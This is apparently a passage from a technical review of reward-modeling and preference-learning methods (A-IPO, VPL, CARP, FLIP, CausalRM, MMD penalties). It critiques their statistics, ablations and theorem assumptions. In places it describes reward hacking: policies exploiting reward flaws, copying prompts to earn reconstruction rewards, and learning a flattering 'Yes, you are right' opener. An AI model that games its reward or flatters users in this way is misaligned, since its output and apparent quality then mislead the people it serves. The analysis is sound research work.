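Wang and colleagues say the robustness is "primarily attributable" to the latent intention variable. Their evidence is that defense success fell by 8.6 points with GPT2-Large and 7.4 with Pythia when the policy received the same average intent vector for every prompt.

The Pythia results don't support the word "primarily". A-IPO beat DPO by 30.5 points with the inferred intent and by 23.1 with a fixed intent, so about three quarters of the gain remained without the inferred intent.

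A fixed vector contains no information about the prompt, so a policy that receives it should learn roughly what a DPO policy learns. With GPT2-Large, the two scored similarly, at 64.9% for the fixed vector and 66.8% for DPO. With Pythia, the fixed vector scored 64.2% and DPO 41.1%. Something other than intent must have produced that difference. The DPO run may have gone badly, or the similarity term may affect the policy through the code in a way that the printed loss doesn't allow.

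The evidence is stronger for GPT2-Large, where the fixed version scored slightly below DPO. Removing the inferred intent therefore eliminated the entire 6.7-point advantage.

How far these differences can be trusted depends partly on the size of the test set. If two models have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

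With 676 prompts and rates around 70%, this comes to 2.5 points. An approximate 95% interval extends about 5 points either way:

| A-IPO compared with | GPT2-Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average intent | +8.6 (3.7 to 13.5) | +7.4 (2.4 to 12.4) |
| No similarity term | +4.2 (−0.6 to 9.0) | +2.9 (−2.0 to 7.8) |
| GDPO | +5.4 (0.6 to 10.2) | +11.3 (6.3 to 16.3) |
| DPO | +6.7 (1.8 to 11.6) | +30.5 (25.5 to 35.5) |

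With both models, inferring the intent improved results over fixing it by more than the sampling error. The similarity term may have contributed nothing in either case.

Both versions answered the same 676 prompts, but these intervals treat them as if they had answered different ones. Results for individual prompts would allow a more precise test. The 4.2-point difference amounts to about 28 prompts. If the two versions got different results on only 100 prompts, with 64 favoring one version and 36 the other, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the difference would be clear. If they differed on 250 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the difference would remain doubtful.

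Other evidence also supports the similarity term. Wang and colleagues ran the same ablation on REAL-PREF and on a set of opinion questions, and every measure they report fell for both models, 26 out of 26. Measures from the same run tend to move together, so it is safer to count six results, one for each of the two models on each of three benchmarks. If the term did nothing, the chance of all six falling would be 1 in 64.

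Sampling error also leaves out the variation between training runs. The table has one figure for each version, and Pythia's DPO result suggests that a single run can fall far from the expected result. A-IPO also had an advantage in tuning, because Wang and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and two of $\gamma$ and kept the best combination, while DPO and SFT have neither setting. If six runs with the same expected quality vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best one gains up to 2.5 points. Training each version with several random seeds, and tuning the baselines equally, would show how much of the 7 to 9 points comes from the intent.

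### Intent scores and defense scores

If a better grasp of intent makes a policy ignore distractors, versions that identify the intent more accurately should also defend better. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each predicted intent matches the true one. They describe this as a check on the intention model, but they also report scores for DPO and SFT, presumably because those policies, like GDPO's, write out an intent before responding.

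Intent identification and defense success rise together fairly well with GPT2-Large, but not with Pythia. The full method identified the intent in 85.9% of cases and the version without the similarity term in 70.5%, yet their defense success rates differed by only 2.9 points. DPO and the version with a fixed intent identified the intent at almost equal rates, 63.8% and 65.3%, but their defense success rates differed by 23.1 points.

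In another check, GPT-4 judges whether the response itself expresses the intent. With GPT2-Large, A-IPO and DPO scored about the same, at 41.0% and 41.1%, even though A-IPO's defense success was 6.7 points higher. With Pythia, A-IPO scored 38.2% and DPO scored 25.3%.

These scores are also low in absolute terms. A-IPO's responses with GPT2-Large passed the defense test 73.5% of the time and expressed the intent 41.0% of the time, so at least 32.5% of the responses passed the first check but failed the second. Such a response might stay on the main question without giving the user what they wanted. The two checks also use different instructions, so some of the gap may come from how GPT-4 interprets "faithfully expresses" when the intent is a short label and the response is a single fact.

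Wang and colleagues offer larger reward margins as further evidence of robustness. On REAL-PREF, the full method had larger margins throughout training than the version without the similarity term. But their definition of the margin includes $\lambda$ times the similarity gap, which raises the full method's margin from the start whenever the chosen response is closer to the intent than the rejected one. The margin without this term would show whether training had changed how the policy separates the two responses.

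### Other distractors and prompts without any

The training and test sets contain the same kind of distractor, so a policy can do well on the test by learning to recognize that kind. Whimsical questions about aliens and time travel are easy to spot among requests for facts. A policy that ignored anything whimsical would do well on ATTACK-PREF but fail a user who wanted to know about time travel. If the unrelated question always comes last, as in the elephant prompt, a policy could do just as well by answering only what comes first.

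Changing the distractor at test time would expose both shortcuts. The tester could put the unrelated question first, replace it with another serious MKQA question, or use an empty statement. Long distractors are a separate problem because the classifier reads at most 512 tokens. The 10,000 tokens of nonsense that Zhang and colleagues put before their questions would far exceed that limit, so the classifier might never receive the actual request.

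The benchmark also lacks a control that uses prompts without distractors. A response fails if it answers the elephant question or if it doesn't give a sensible answer to the main one. If A-IPO's policy answered 75% of the main questions appropriately when they appeared alone, its 73.5% with distractors would mean that the distractors did almost no harm. If it managed 95% alone, they would have lowered its score by more than 20 points. The same control might explain why the untrained models scored under 20%, which probably reflects an inability to follow instructions more than a tendency to answer the distractor.

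ATTACK-PREF rewards a policy for dropping the second request in a prompt, because GPT-4 penalizes any response that answers both. A check on sensitivity would need prompts with two questions that the user wants answered, such as "What is the capital of Peru, and what language do people speak there?" Adding these to the test would show whether A-IPO distinguishes a genuine second question from one it should ignore. The result depends on the intent labels, since a classifier trained only on prompts with one genuine question may have no label for two.

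The gains may not carry over to larger models. GPT2-Large and Pythia-2.8B need a good deal of training before they answer questions at all, so a label that points to the right question may help them more than a model that already answers most questions well.

All of these results concern what a policy writes, and they do not show whether a distractor changes the ranking of two fixed responses. A-IPO's policy has an implicit reward that could be used to test this. A test could score the correct and the wrong rule for even numbers with and without the elephant question, with the classifier inferring the intent each time. The distractor could change the margin between the two scores through the words of the prompt or by changing the intent vector. A second run with the vector held fixed would separate the two effects.

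### Inferring the user instead of the prompt

An intent computed from the prompt can't distinguish the 80 users from the 20, because they all typed the same words. Some methods therefore use the latent variable to describe the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), in which an encoder reads several preference pairs that one user has already labeled and outputs a distribution over a latent variable $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input.

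The training objective is much like A-IPO's, with a Bradley–Terry term that depends on $z$ and a penalty that keeps the encoder's distribution close to a prior. But the encoder infers $z$ from the user's earlier choices, as $q(z \mid \text{the user's earlier choices})$, while A-IPO's encoder infers the intent from the prompt, as $q(\mathcal{I} \mid x)$. The earlier choices add information that isn't in the prompt, so they can lower the best achievable loss.

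A few earlier choices can be strong evidence of what a user prefers. Suppose that in comparisons like the elephant one, users who like having both questions answered pick the double answer 90% of the time and everyone else picks it 10% of the time. Before any evidence, a user has a 20% chance of belonging to the first group. One earlier choice of the double answer raises this to 69%, and two raise it to 95%. Poddar and colleagues also use the uncertainty in $z$ to choose which comparisons to show a new user, so they need fewer labels.

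VPL only requires the developer to know which pairs came from the same person. The VPL paper reports improvements of 10–25% over earlier methods in tests on language datasets with conflicting preferences.

Real users are harder to predict. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) tested VPL on people who had compared pairs of chatbot responses in two public datasets. The test included only users with at least five pairs, and only pairs on which several automated judges disagreed. VPL correctly predicted 55–57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena, where the median user had seven pairs, and about 58% in PRISM, where the median was 22. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error on the Chatbot Arena figures is almost 6 points.

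Ryan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the labels, because a choice between two responses doesn't reveal why the user made it. Someone who picked the double answer may have liked its tone. In their method, a language model proposes reasons for a user's past choices, keeps those that help predict the same user's other choices, and writes a short description of the person. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM, scoring higher than VPL on one dataset and lower on the other.

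A description of the user isn't enough to identify a stray sentence. Someone who usually likes both questions answered may still paste in a line by accident, and their earlier choices would then wrongly suggest responding to it. Asking the user is more direct. CLIPR, a method from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), learns rules about a user's preferences through conversation. The user then accepts each decision or names a better one, and the method uses this feedback to correct mistaken rules. For the elephant prompt, asking the user once whether they want both answers would supply the label that A-IPO's classifier has to infer.

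## Scoring responses by how well they reveal the prompt

A-IPO and the personalized methods infer the user's intent from the prompt or the user's history. CARP, the reward-training method from Lu and colleagues, uses the response instead, on the assumption that a decoder should be able to reconstruct the prompt from a response that serves the intent. A generic response such as "What a thoughtful question, I'd be delighted to help!" would score poorly because it could follow almost any prompt.

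### From the response back to the prompt

Lu and colleagues started with 20,000 prompts from two instruction datasets, one for reasoning and code and one for everyday dialogue. Each prompt came with one response, and DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models each wrote another. The four responses should share what the prompt asked for but differ in style.

Llama 3 8B then reads each response. Its internal state at any layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a single one of them rarely means anything by itself, because each concept spreads over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder translates the list into something easier to use. As *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety features in reward models, explains, it represents the state $\mathbf{h}$ as a combination of a few items from a much larger stock of learned features:

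$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{f}_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0.$$

Training makes the squared difference between the two sides small while keeping most of the weights $z_i$ at zero. For the rule about even numbers, the nonzero weights might belong to features for arithmetic, definitions and a formal tone. Researchers name a feature only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it.

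Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model itself. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) looks for features that distinguish normal reasoning steps from steps that exploit a flaw in the reward, and removes their influence on the score. *IR³* (2026) breaks a reward into a sum of contributions from individual features, which a person can inspect. CARP uses an existing autoencoder that has 131,072 features and was built for Llama 3 8B, and keeps only the 192 strongest features for each response.

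A linear decoder turns those features, $u(y)$, into a guess at the prompt's embedding, $e(x)$. The embedding is Llama's internal state at the last token of the prompt, taken from the 14th layer. The score is the squared error of the guess:

$$s(x,y) = \lVert L\,u(y) + b - e(x) \rVert^2.$$

Training fits the matrix $L$ and the constant $b$ to minimize this error across all 80,000 responses. A lower score means a better match. For the question "Are tacos a Mexican food dish?", a plain answer scored 0.7713, and a gushing rewrite containing the phrase "a delightful dish" scored 0.7767.

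### What the theorem requires

Lu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned decoder comes close to an ideal decoder whose output depends only on the intent. A second theorem extends this result to new responses, so the decoder's reconstructions from them should be nearly independent of artifacts such as length and flattery.

The proof assumes the additive split described earlier, with an artifact part that averages to zero whatever the intent. Lengthening a response would therefore have to shift its embedding in much the same way for a recipe as for a letter of condolence. Length also depends on the request, since people who ask for an essay get long responses, so its effect may not average to zero for every intent. Comparing the embeddings of responses before and after lengthening would show how far the assumption is off.

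Some of the other conditions fail because there are fewer responses than features. The proof inverts a matrix estimated from the responses, with one row and one column for each of the 131,072 features. That matrix has no inverse when it is estimated from only 80,000 responses.

The proof also requires that artifacts not change which 192 features are strongest. It bounds the chance of a change by $2k\,e^{-\delta^2/8\sigma^2}$, where $k$ is the number of features, $\sigma$ the scale of the artifacts, and $\delta$ the gap between the weakest feature kept and the strongest one dropped. The bound falls to 1% only when $\delta$ is almost 12 times $\sigma$. The gap between the 192nd and 193rd strongest of 131,072 features is probably much smaller than that.

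Even if every condition held, the second theorem would allow a large error. Its bound includes a term that more training data doesn't reduce, proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, which is about 362 times the artifact scale. The theorem gives a reason to average over several responses, but it doesn't show that this decoder ignores artifacts.

### Rewrites and rejected responses

The first experiment used 300 preference pairs, 100 each on helpfulness, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every chosen response to be either longer or more flattering without changing its content. The decoder gave the original the better score in 87.7% of cases.

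This result is useful, but it differs from the theorem's prediction. If the score ignored artifacts, an original and a rewrite with the same content would score about the same, and the original would score higher about half the time. Instead, the decoder penalizes the added style. This may be because only 192 features are kept, so features for compliments displace features for the subject.

Two comparisons bear on the design:

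| Decoder | Original beats rewrite | Chosen beats rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 prompts, one response each | 79.3% | 48.3% |
| 80,000 prompts, one response each | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| 20,000 prompts, four responses each | 87.7% | 48.7% |
| The same, without the sparse autoencoder | 74.7% | 60.0% |

Using four responses per prompt did better than using four times as many prompts, although the 4.4-point difference is within the sampling error for 300 pairs. The autoencoder made a bigger difference, and nearly all of its benefit came from the helpfulness pairs, where accuracy rose from 51% to 86%.

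The last column is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues treat 50% as the target, because a score unrelated to human choices can add information that the labels lack. But if people tend to choose the response that serves their intent, a measure of intent should favor the chosen response at least slightly more than half the time, and this one favors it only 48.7% of the time. Without the autoencoder the rate was above half, so the autoencoder may have removed some information about quality along with the style. The score seems to measure how directly a response addresses its subject, and a response that gives the wrong rule for even numbers does that as well as one that gives the correct rule.

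### Training with the score

For the main experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and trained reward models on 70,000 preference pairs, starting from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained for two epochs, or passes through the data, and used the offset only in the second. The offset makes the model learn a larger margin when the chosen response matches the prompt better.

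The constant $k$ that multiplies the difference in reconstruction error is very large, at 64,000 for the 9B model. Differences in the score are small, since only about 7% of the training pairs exceed 0.005, but a difference of just 0.001 becomes an offset of 64. Ordinary reward margins are a few points. If the published values are on the same scale, the logistic function is saturated for most pairs:

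- If the chosen response matches the prompt better by 0.001, the pair gets an update at full strength, however well the model already ranks it.
- If the rejected response matches better by 0.001, the update is practically zero.

CARP works much like a filter. It trains strongly on pairs where the label agrees with the reconstruction score and skips most of the pairs where they disagree. The formula for the final reward, the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the score, applies at a minimum where margins are in the tens or hundreds, which the roughly 270 updates in the second epoch are unlikely to reach. A run with the disagreeing pairs deleted would show whether the offset adds anything beyond filtering.

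The main comparison is accuracy on RewardBench. The baseline RRM trains on recombined preference pairs meant to cancel out artifacts.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| 2B, RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 2B, CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |
| 9B, ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
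| 9B, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| 9B, CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |

CARP raised the 9B model's accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, which is 108 more correct pairs out of 2,985. Reasoning gained 100 pairs and Chat Hard 25, while Safety lost 11 and Chat 6. Nearly all of the net improvement came from Reasoning, which includes the mathematics problems whose layout reveals the chosen response. Separate figures for mathematics and code would show whether that layout contributed to the improvement.

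CARP scores 0.9 points higher than RRM with the 9B model and 1.0 points lower with the 2B model, and both differences are within sampling error. At 2B, CARP scores higher only if the four categories count equally. RRM does better on reasoning at both sizes and much worse on safety.

The comparison also favors CARP because Lu and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and reported the one that scored best on RewardBench, the same benchmark used for the comparison. For RRM, they used the settings recommended in its original paper, even though they had to change how it handles ties to fit Bradley–Terry training. With the 9B model, the smallest $k$ they tried, 4,000, gave 83.04%, slightly below ordinary training.

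The reward models then picked the best of eight drafts for each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rate was 40.99% with either reward model. After adjustment for length, it was 48.31% with the ordinary model and 49.94% with CARP, whose picks averaged 1,611 characters instead of 1,667. The 1.6-point gain is within the sampling error for the benchmark's 805 questions, so the safest conclusion is that CARP selected slightly shorter responses of about the same quality.

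### Why good refusals look off topic

Suppose a user asks how to make a poison. A response that explains how reveals the request almost perfectly, while "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" reveals very little. The reconstruction score therefore favors the harmful response, and the offset makes training skip the pairs that would teach the model to prefer the refusal.

Lu and colleagues limit the damage with a threshold. If the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, they drop the offset and train on the pair in the ordinary way. The 2B model shows how much depends on this setting:

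| Threshold | Safety | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no offset | 83.24 | 72.46 |
| 0 | 77.97 | 73.94 |
| 0.005 | 79.05 | 74.54 |
| 0.01 | 77.57 | 73.13 |
| 1.0 | 65.68 | 66.83 |

The threshold of 0, which they describe as the version without thresholding, is the strictest version by their formula, since it drops the offset whenever the rejected response matches better. A threshold of 1.0 practically never drops the offset, and it makes the model 5.6 points worse overall than ordinary training does. CARP's gains at this size therefore depend on exempting a small share of the pairs from the method.

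The threshold is applied only to the size of the gap, so it can't distinguish a refusal from an off-topic response, since both have a large error. If annotators chose an off-topic response for its charm, the threshold would preserve that label too. A classifier for harmful requests would be a more direct way to decide when a response should depart from what the prompt asked.

### Off-topic rewrites

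In one experiment, Lu and colleagues tested off-topic content directly. They wrote two longer versions of each chosen response, one that stayed on topic and one with "slight topical drift", and counted how often a reward model scored the on-topic version higher.

| Reward model | Ordinary | CARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 39.8% | 56.4% |
| 9B | 50.0% | 64.2% |

The improvement is similar at both sizes, but its precision is uncertain because the number of pairs is unclear. The description mentions 300 pairs, and the results cover only the helpfulness category, which would leave 100. CARP's 64.2% is not a possible result with either number. All eight percentages from this test and its companion test on length are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 pairs. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for CARP's result runs from about 60% to 68%. With 100, it would run from about 55% to 74%, and the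 improvement over the ordinary model would be barely distinguishable from chance.

The off-topic version drifts only mildly. In the published example, the user asks why the Kardashians are so famous. Both versions cover the family's television show and businesses, and the off-topic one adds some reflections on social media and celebrity. A response that talked only about elephants would be a much easier case, so the scores are weak evidence of how CARP would handle it.

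Length may also contribute. In the example, the off-topic version is much longer. The companion test compares a long and a short version of the same on-topic response, and CARP moved the 9B result from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference. Lu and colleagues don't specify which version counts as correct. If the ordinary model preferred the longer one, losing that preference would by itself help CARP choose the shorter, on-topic version in the drift test. Rewrites of equal length would separate the effect of length from that of topic.

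In all of these comparisons, the off-topic text is in the response, not the prompt. The experiment shows that CARP somewhat lowers the scores of off-topic responses, but it doesn't test whether a distractor in the prompt changes the ranking.

### If the distractor is in the prompt

What follows is an inference from the formula, which nobody has tested. CARP compares the reconstruction with the embedding of the entire prompt, including any irrelevant text. If a distractor shifts that embedding by $q$, and $\hat e(y)$ is the decoder's guess from response $y$, the gap between two responses' errors changes by

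$$-2\,q \cdot \big(\hat e(y_1) - \hat e(y_2)\big).$$

The rest of the change is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The remaining change favors the response that talks about the distractor, because its reconstruction points in the distractor's direction.

To see the size of the problem, imagine embeddings with just two numbers, one for arithmetic and one for animals. The request about even numbers is (1, 0), and adding the elephants makes it (1, 1). Suppose the decoder reconstructs (0.9, 0) from either rule, (0.8, 0.6) from the double answer and (0, 0.9) from the elephant answer. The errors are then:

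| Response | Request alone | With the elephants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Wrong rule | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Double answer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Elephant answer | 1.81 | 1.01 |

Adding the elephant question to the prompt makes the response that answers both questions the best match, and the response that answers only the elephant question ties with the one that gives the correct rule. A real embedding might shift less than this, or it might shift more, because it comes from the last token and the elephant question ends the prompt. A stray username should be nearly harmless, because hardly any response would point toward it and the change would cancel out.

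The finished reward model doesn't use the decoder, so a distractor could have this effect only through the training data. If annotators chose the double answer for such a prompt, CARP would train on that pair at full strength. If they chose the correct rule, CARP would skip the pair, or train on it in the ordinary way if the gap exceeded the threshold. With few such prompts in the data, the effect on the finished model might be too small to notice. An easy first step in testing this would be to score the four responses with the decoder, with and without the elephant question.

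### Other rewards that reconstruct the request

Judging an answer by the question it implies predates CARP. In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text in reverse order, so that it predicts questions from answers. They picked the best of several responses by the probability this model assigned to the original question. This improved the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by up to 5% over picking by the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses. A question reconstructed from a response can also expose a disguised harmful request, and passing that question to a safety filter greatly reduced the number of attacks the filter missed.

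The closest parallel to CARP is FLIP, from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026). FLIP needs no training. A small language model reads a response and infers the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The reward is an F1 score for the word overlap between the inferred and real instructions, combining the share of the inferred instruction's words that appear in the real one with the share of the real instruction's words that appear in the inferred one.

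FLIP was tested with 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table compares FLIP with the best of three ways of asking the same models for a judgment directly, and with a small reward model trained on preferences.

| Subset | Best prompted judge | FLIP | Skywork-V2, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
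| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% | 79.5% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% | 58.0% |
| Precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% | 71.6% |

Answers that a program couldn't read counted as errors, which is why the judges often score below 25%. Among readable answers, FLIP reached 61.3% on the Focus subset and between 29% and 40% on the others. So reconstruction is good at detecting off-topic responses but much weaker at identifying which on-topic response is correct, which fits the chance-level result for CARP's decoder. Wang, Brahman and colleagues left out the safety subset because refusals reverse the signal.

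Their comparison of similarity measures may also matter for CARP, whose decoder works entirely with embeddings. Word overlap averaged 37.4% across four models, and embedding similarity averaged 27.7%. They point out that embeddings rate "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as similar even though confusing the two ruins an answer.

The problem with distractors is also easy to calculate for FLIP. The full elephant prompt has eight words, not counting articles, and five of them are about even numbers. If the model infers exactly the question or questions that a response answers, the correct rule scores 1.00 for the request alone and the double answer scores 0.77. Adding the elephant question swaps these two scores and raises the elephant answer's score from 0 to 0.55. Wang, Brahman and colleagues present low scores for partly answered prompts as a strength, which they are if the user wanted every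 part answered, but they didn't test prompts with an irrelevant part.

A policy could also try to earn this reward by repeating the prompt, distractor included. This didn't happen in the FLIP run, where the share of responses that copied the full prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3% after training and paraphrases stayed at about 35%. An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take the risk more seriously in *Cycle-Consistent Search*. They reward a search agent when another model can reconstruct the user's question from the agent's searches and the results. To prevent copying, they remove the final answer and replace names in the search queries with generic tags. Their agents performed about as well as those trained with known correct answers. But the reward treats an ideal search as a lossless record of the question, so an agent given the elephant prompt would presumably earn more by looking up elephants too.

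Other recent work on agents and reasoning also uses reconstruction. *Iron* (2026) uses a similar reward for each step of a virtual agent. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) checks whether a model's hidden reasoning still contains the details of the question, which it calls a structural check "rather than a certificate of correctness". *IntentScore* (2026) also rewards matching an intent, but the intent is the agent's own plan for its next action.

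A reward can compare responses with a list of intents instead of the whole prompt. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for a system that suggests follow-up questions. A language model infers several separate intents from the conversation, human annotators verify them, and the reward measures how many of them the suggestions cover. The method scores suggested questions rather than answers, and it gives every intent equal weight. For the elephant prompt, it would therefore reward suggestions about elephants unless the annotators had removed elephants from the list.

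## Splitting a reward model's representation into relevant and irrelevant parts

Reconstruction rewards compare a response with the whole prompt, including distractors. Other methods divide the reward model's internal representation so that the score depends only on what matters to the user.

### One bottleneck, then two channels

The idea grew out of the information bottleneck, which *InfoRM* (2024) brought to reward modeling. A small latent variable $z$ stands between the language model and the score. In an extended version, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train it to carry as much information as possible about the preference and as little as possible about the input:

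$$\max\; I(z;\text{preference}) - \beta\, I(z;\text{input}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A username that never predicts the winner is left out of $z$, because including it would increase the penalty without improving prediction. But $z$ still keeps an artifact that predicts the winner, even if it has nothing to do with what the user wanted.

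Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, add a second latent variable. Their method, CausalRM, takes the language model's hidden state $h$ at the last token of prompt and response, and an encoder maps it to a reward channel $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a leftover channel $z^{nc}$ of 512. The score is a linear function of $z^c$ alone. The full loss, with the weights from their experiments, is

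$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores.
- $\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reward channel from a standard bell curve, which limits how much the channel can carry.
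- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error of a decoder that rebuilds $h$ from both channels, so that together they keep most of the information.
- $\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}}$ puts the same limit on the leftover channel.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of an adversary, a linear layer that predicts the preference from the leftover channel.

The adversary minimizes its own loss while the encoder maximizes it. A gradient reversal layer between them makes this possible by passing the encoder's output forward unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder's updates make its output less useful to the adversary.

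### An artifact that belongs in the wrong channel

The adversary removes reward information from the leftover channel, but irrelevant text does harm in the reward channel, where only the KL term counteracts it. Suppose a stock opening phrase appears in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, that response is the chosen one 94% of the time, so the phrase alone accounts for a reward margin of $\ln 16 = 2.77$.

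Reliably encoding one yes-or-no fact adds about 1 to the KL term for each response, which raises the loss by 0.002 per pair at CausalRM's weight. Using the phrase can lower the preference loss by as much as 0.32. The total loss is therefore lower if the reward channel encodes the phrase, and the adversary worsens the problem by removing the phrase from the leftover channel.

Yang and colleagues ran this test with these percentages, and CausalRM did well anyway. They trained reward models on dialogue data containing the phrase, then tested them on pairs where responses had a 30% chance of containing it. Compared with the same methods on clean data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM, 4.0 for InfoRM and 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. The algebra doesn't explain this result. One pass through the data may have left training well short of the minimum. Scoring the same responses with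 and without the phrase would show how much of the 2.77 points each model had learned.

### What each part contributes

The next table gives ranking accuracy in percent for CausalRM, CausalRM with parts removed, and an ordinary reward model. "Familiar" pairs come from the same source as the training data, and "new" pairs from other datasets.

| Version | Math, familiar | Math, new | Phrase test, familiar | Phrase test, new |
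|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| One channel only | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| No adversary | 67.0 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| No KL limit on the reward channel | 67.3 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No KL limit on the leftover channel | 64.0 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| No KL limit on either | 60.4 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

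On mathematics, removing any one part of CausalRM eliminates most or all of its advantage over the ordinary model. The figures in the single-channel row are identical to those for the InfoRM baseline, which Yang and colleagues ran with a KL weight of 0.1, 100 times CausalRM's. The row therefore seems to reflect both the loss of the second channel and a much tighter bottleneck.

Without the KL limit on the leftover channel, CausalRM loses 6 to 7 points on familiar pairs, which is surprising because the score never uses that channel. The limit can affect the score only through the parts of the network that both channels share, mainly the language model, which training updates in full. Some of CausalRM's gain may therefore come from steadier training of the language model rather than from separating information into channels.

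Policies trained with CausalRM also performed better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the CausalRM policy correctly answered 74.0% of familiar problems and 89.6% of new ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for the ordinary model's policy. In dialogue, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy on familiar prompts and lost 12.1%.

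CausalRM's scores also varied less with response length. The standard deviation of the average score across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the adversary. However, the groups contain solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A more convincing test measured sensitivity to wrong answers. When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM lowered its score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary model.

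All of these tests concern the response, and none adds irrelevant text to the prompt, although the encoder reads the prompt too. The only evidence on off-topic responses is a few selected examples in which a policy trained with a rival reward model solved a problem and then started an unrelated proof.

### Equalizing scores across a named variable

CausalRM needs no list of what to ignore. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from such a list. They name an irrelevant variable $Z$, such as length, and ask that a score stay the same if $Z$ alone had been different. Texts that differ only in $Z$ are hard to get, so they settle for a weaker condition, that scores have the same distribution at every value of $Z$. They sort the training examples into bins by $Z$ and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

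$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds the function in a chosen family whose average differs most between two distributions, and squares that difference. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The paper's text applies the penalty to the representation, but its final formula applies it to the score. The conditional version computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected responses.

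If a distractor lowers the scores of both responses in a pair by the same amount, the shift cancels from the margin, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't correct it. This penalty can, because the shift moves one bin's distribution away from the others.

Equal distributions don't guarantee equal scores, though. Suppose the elephants flip one pair from right to wrong and another from wrong to right:

| | Without the elephants | With the elephants |
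|---|---|---|
| Pair A: chosen, rejected | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pair B: chosen, rejected | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In each column, one chosen response scores 1 and the other scores 0, and the same is true of the rejected responses. So both versions of the penalty are zero, even though both rankings have reversed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

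### Four biases, two of them in the prompt

Their test of flattery uses prompts in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20%. After reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

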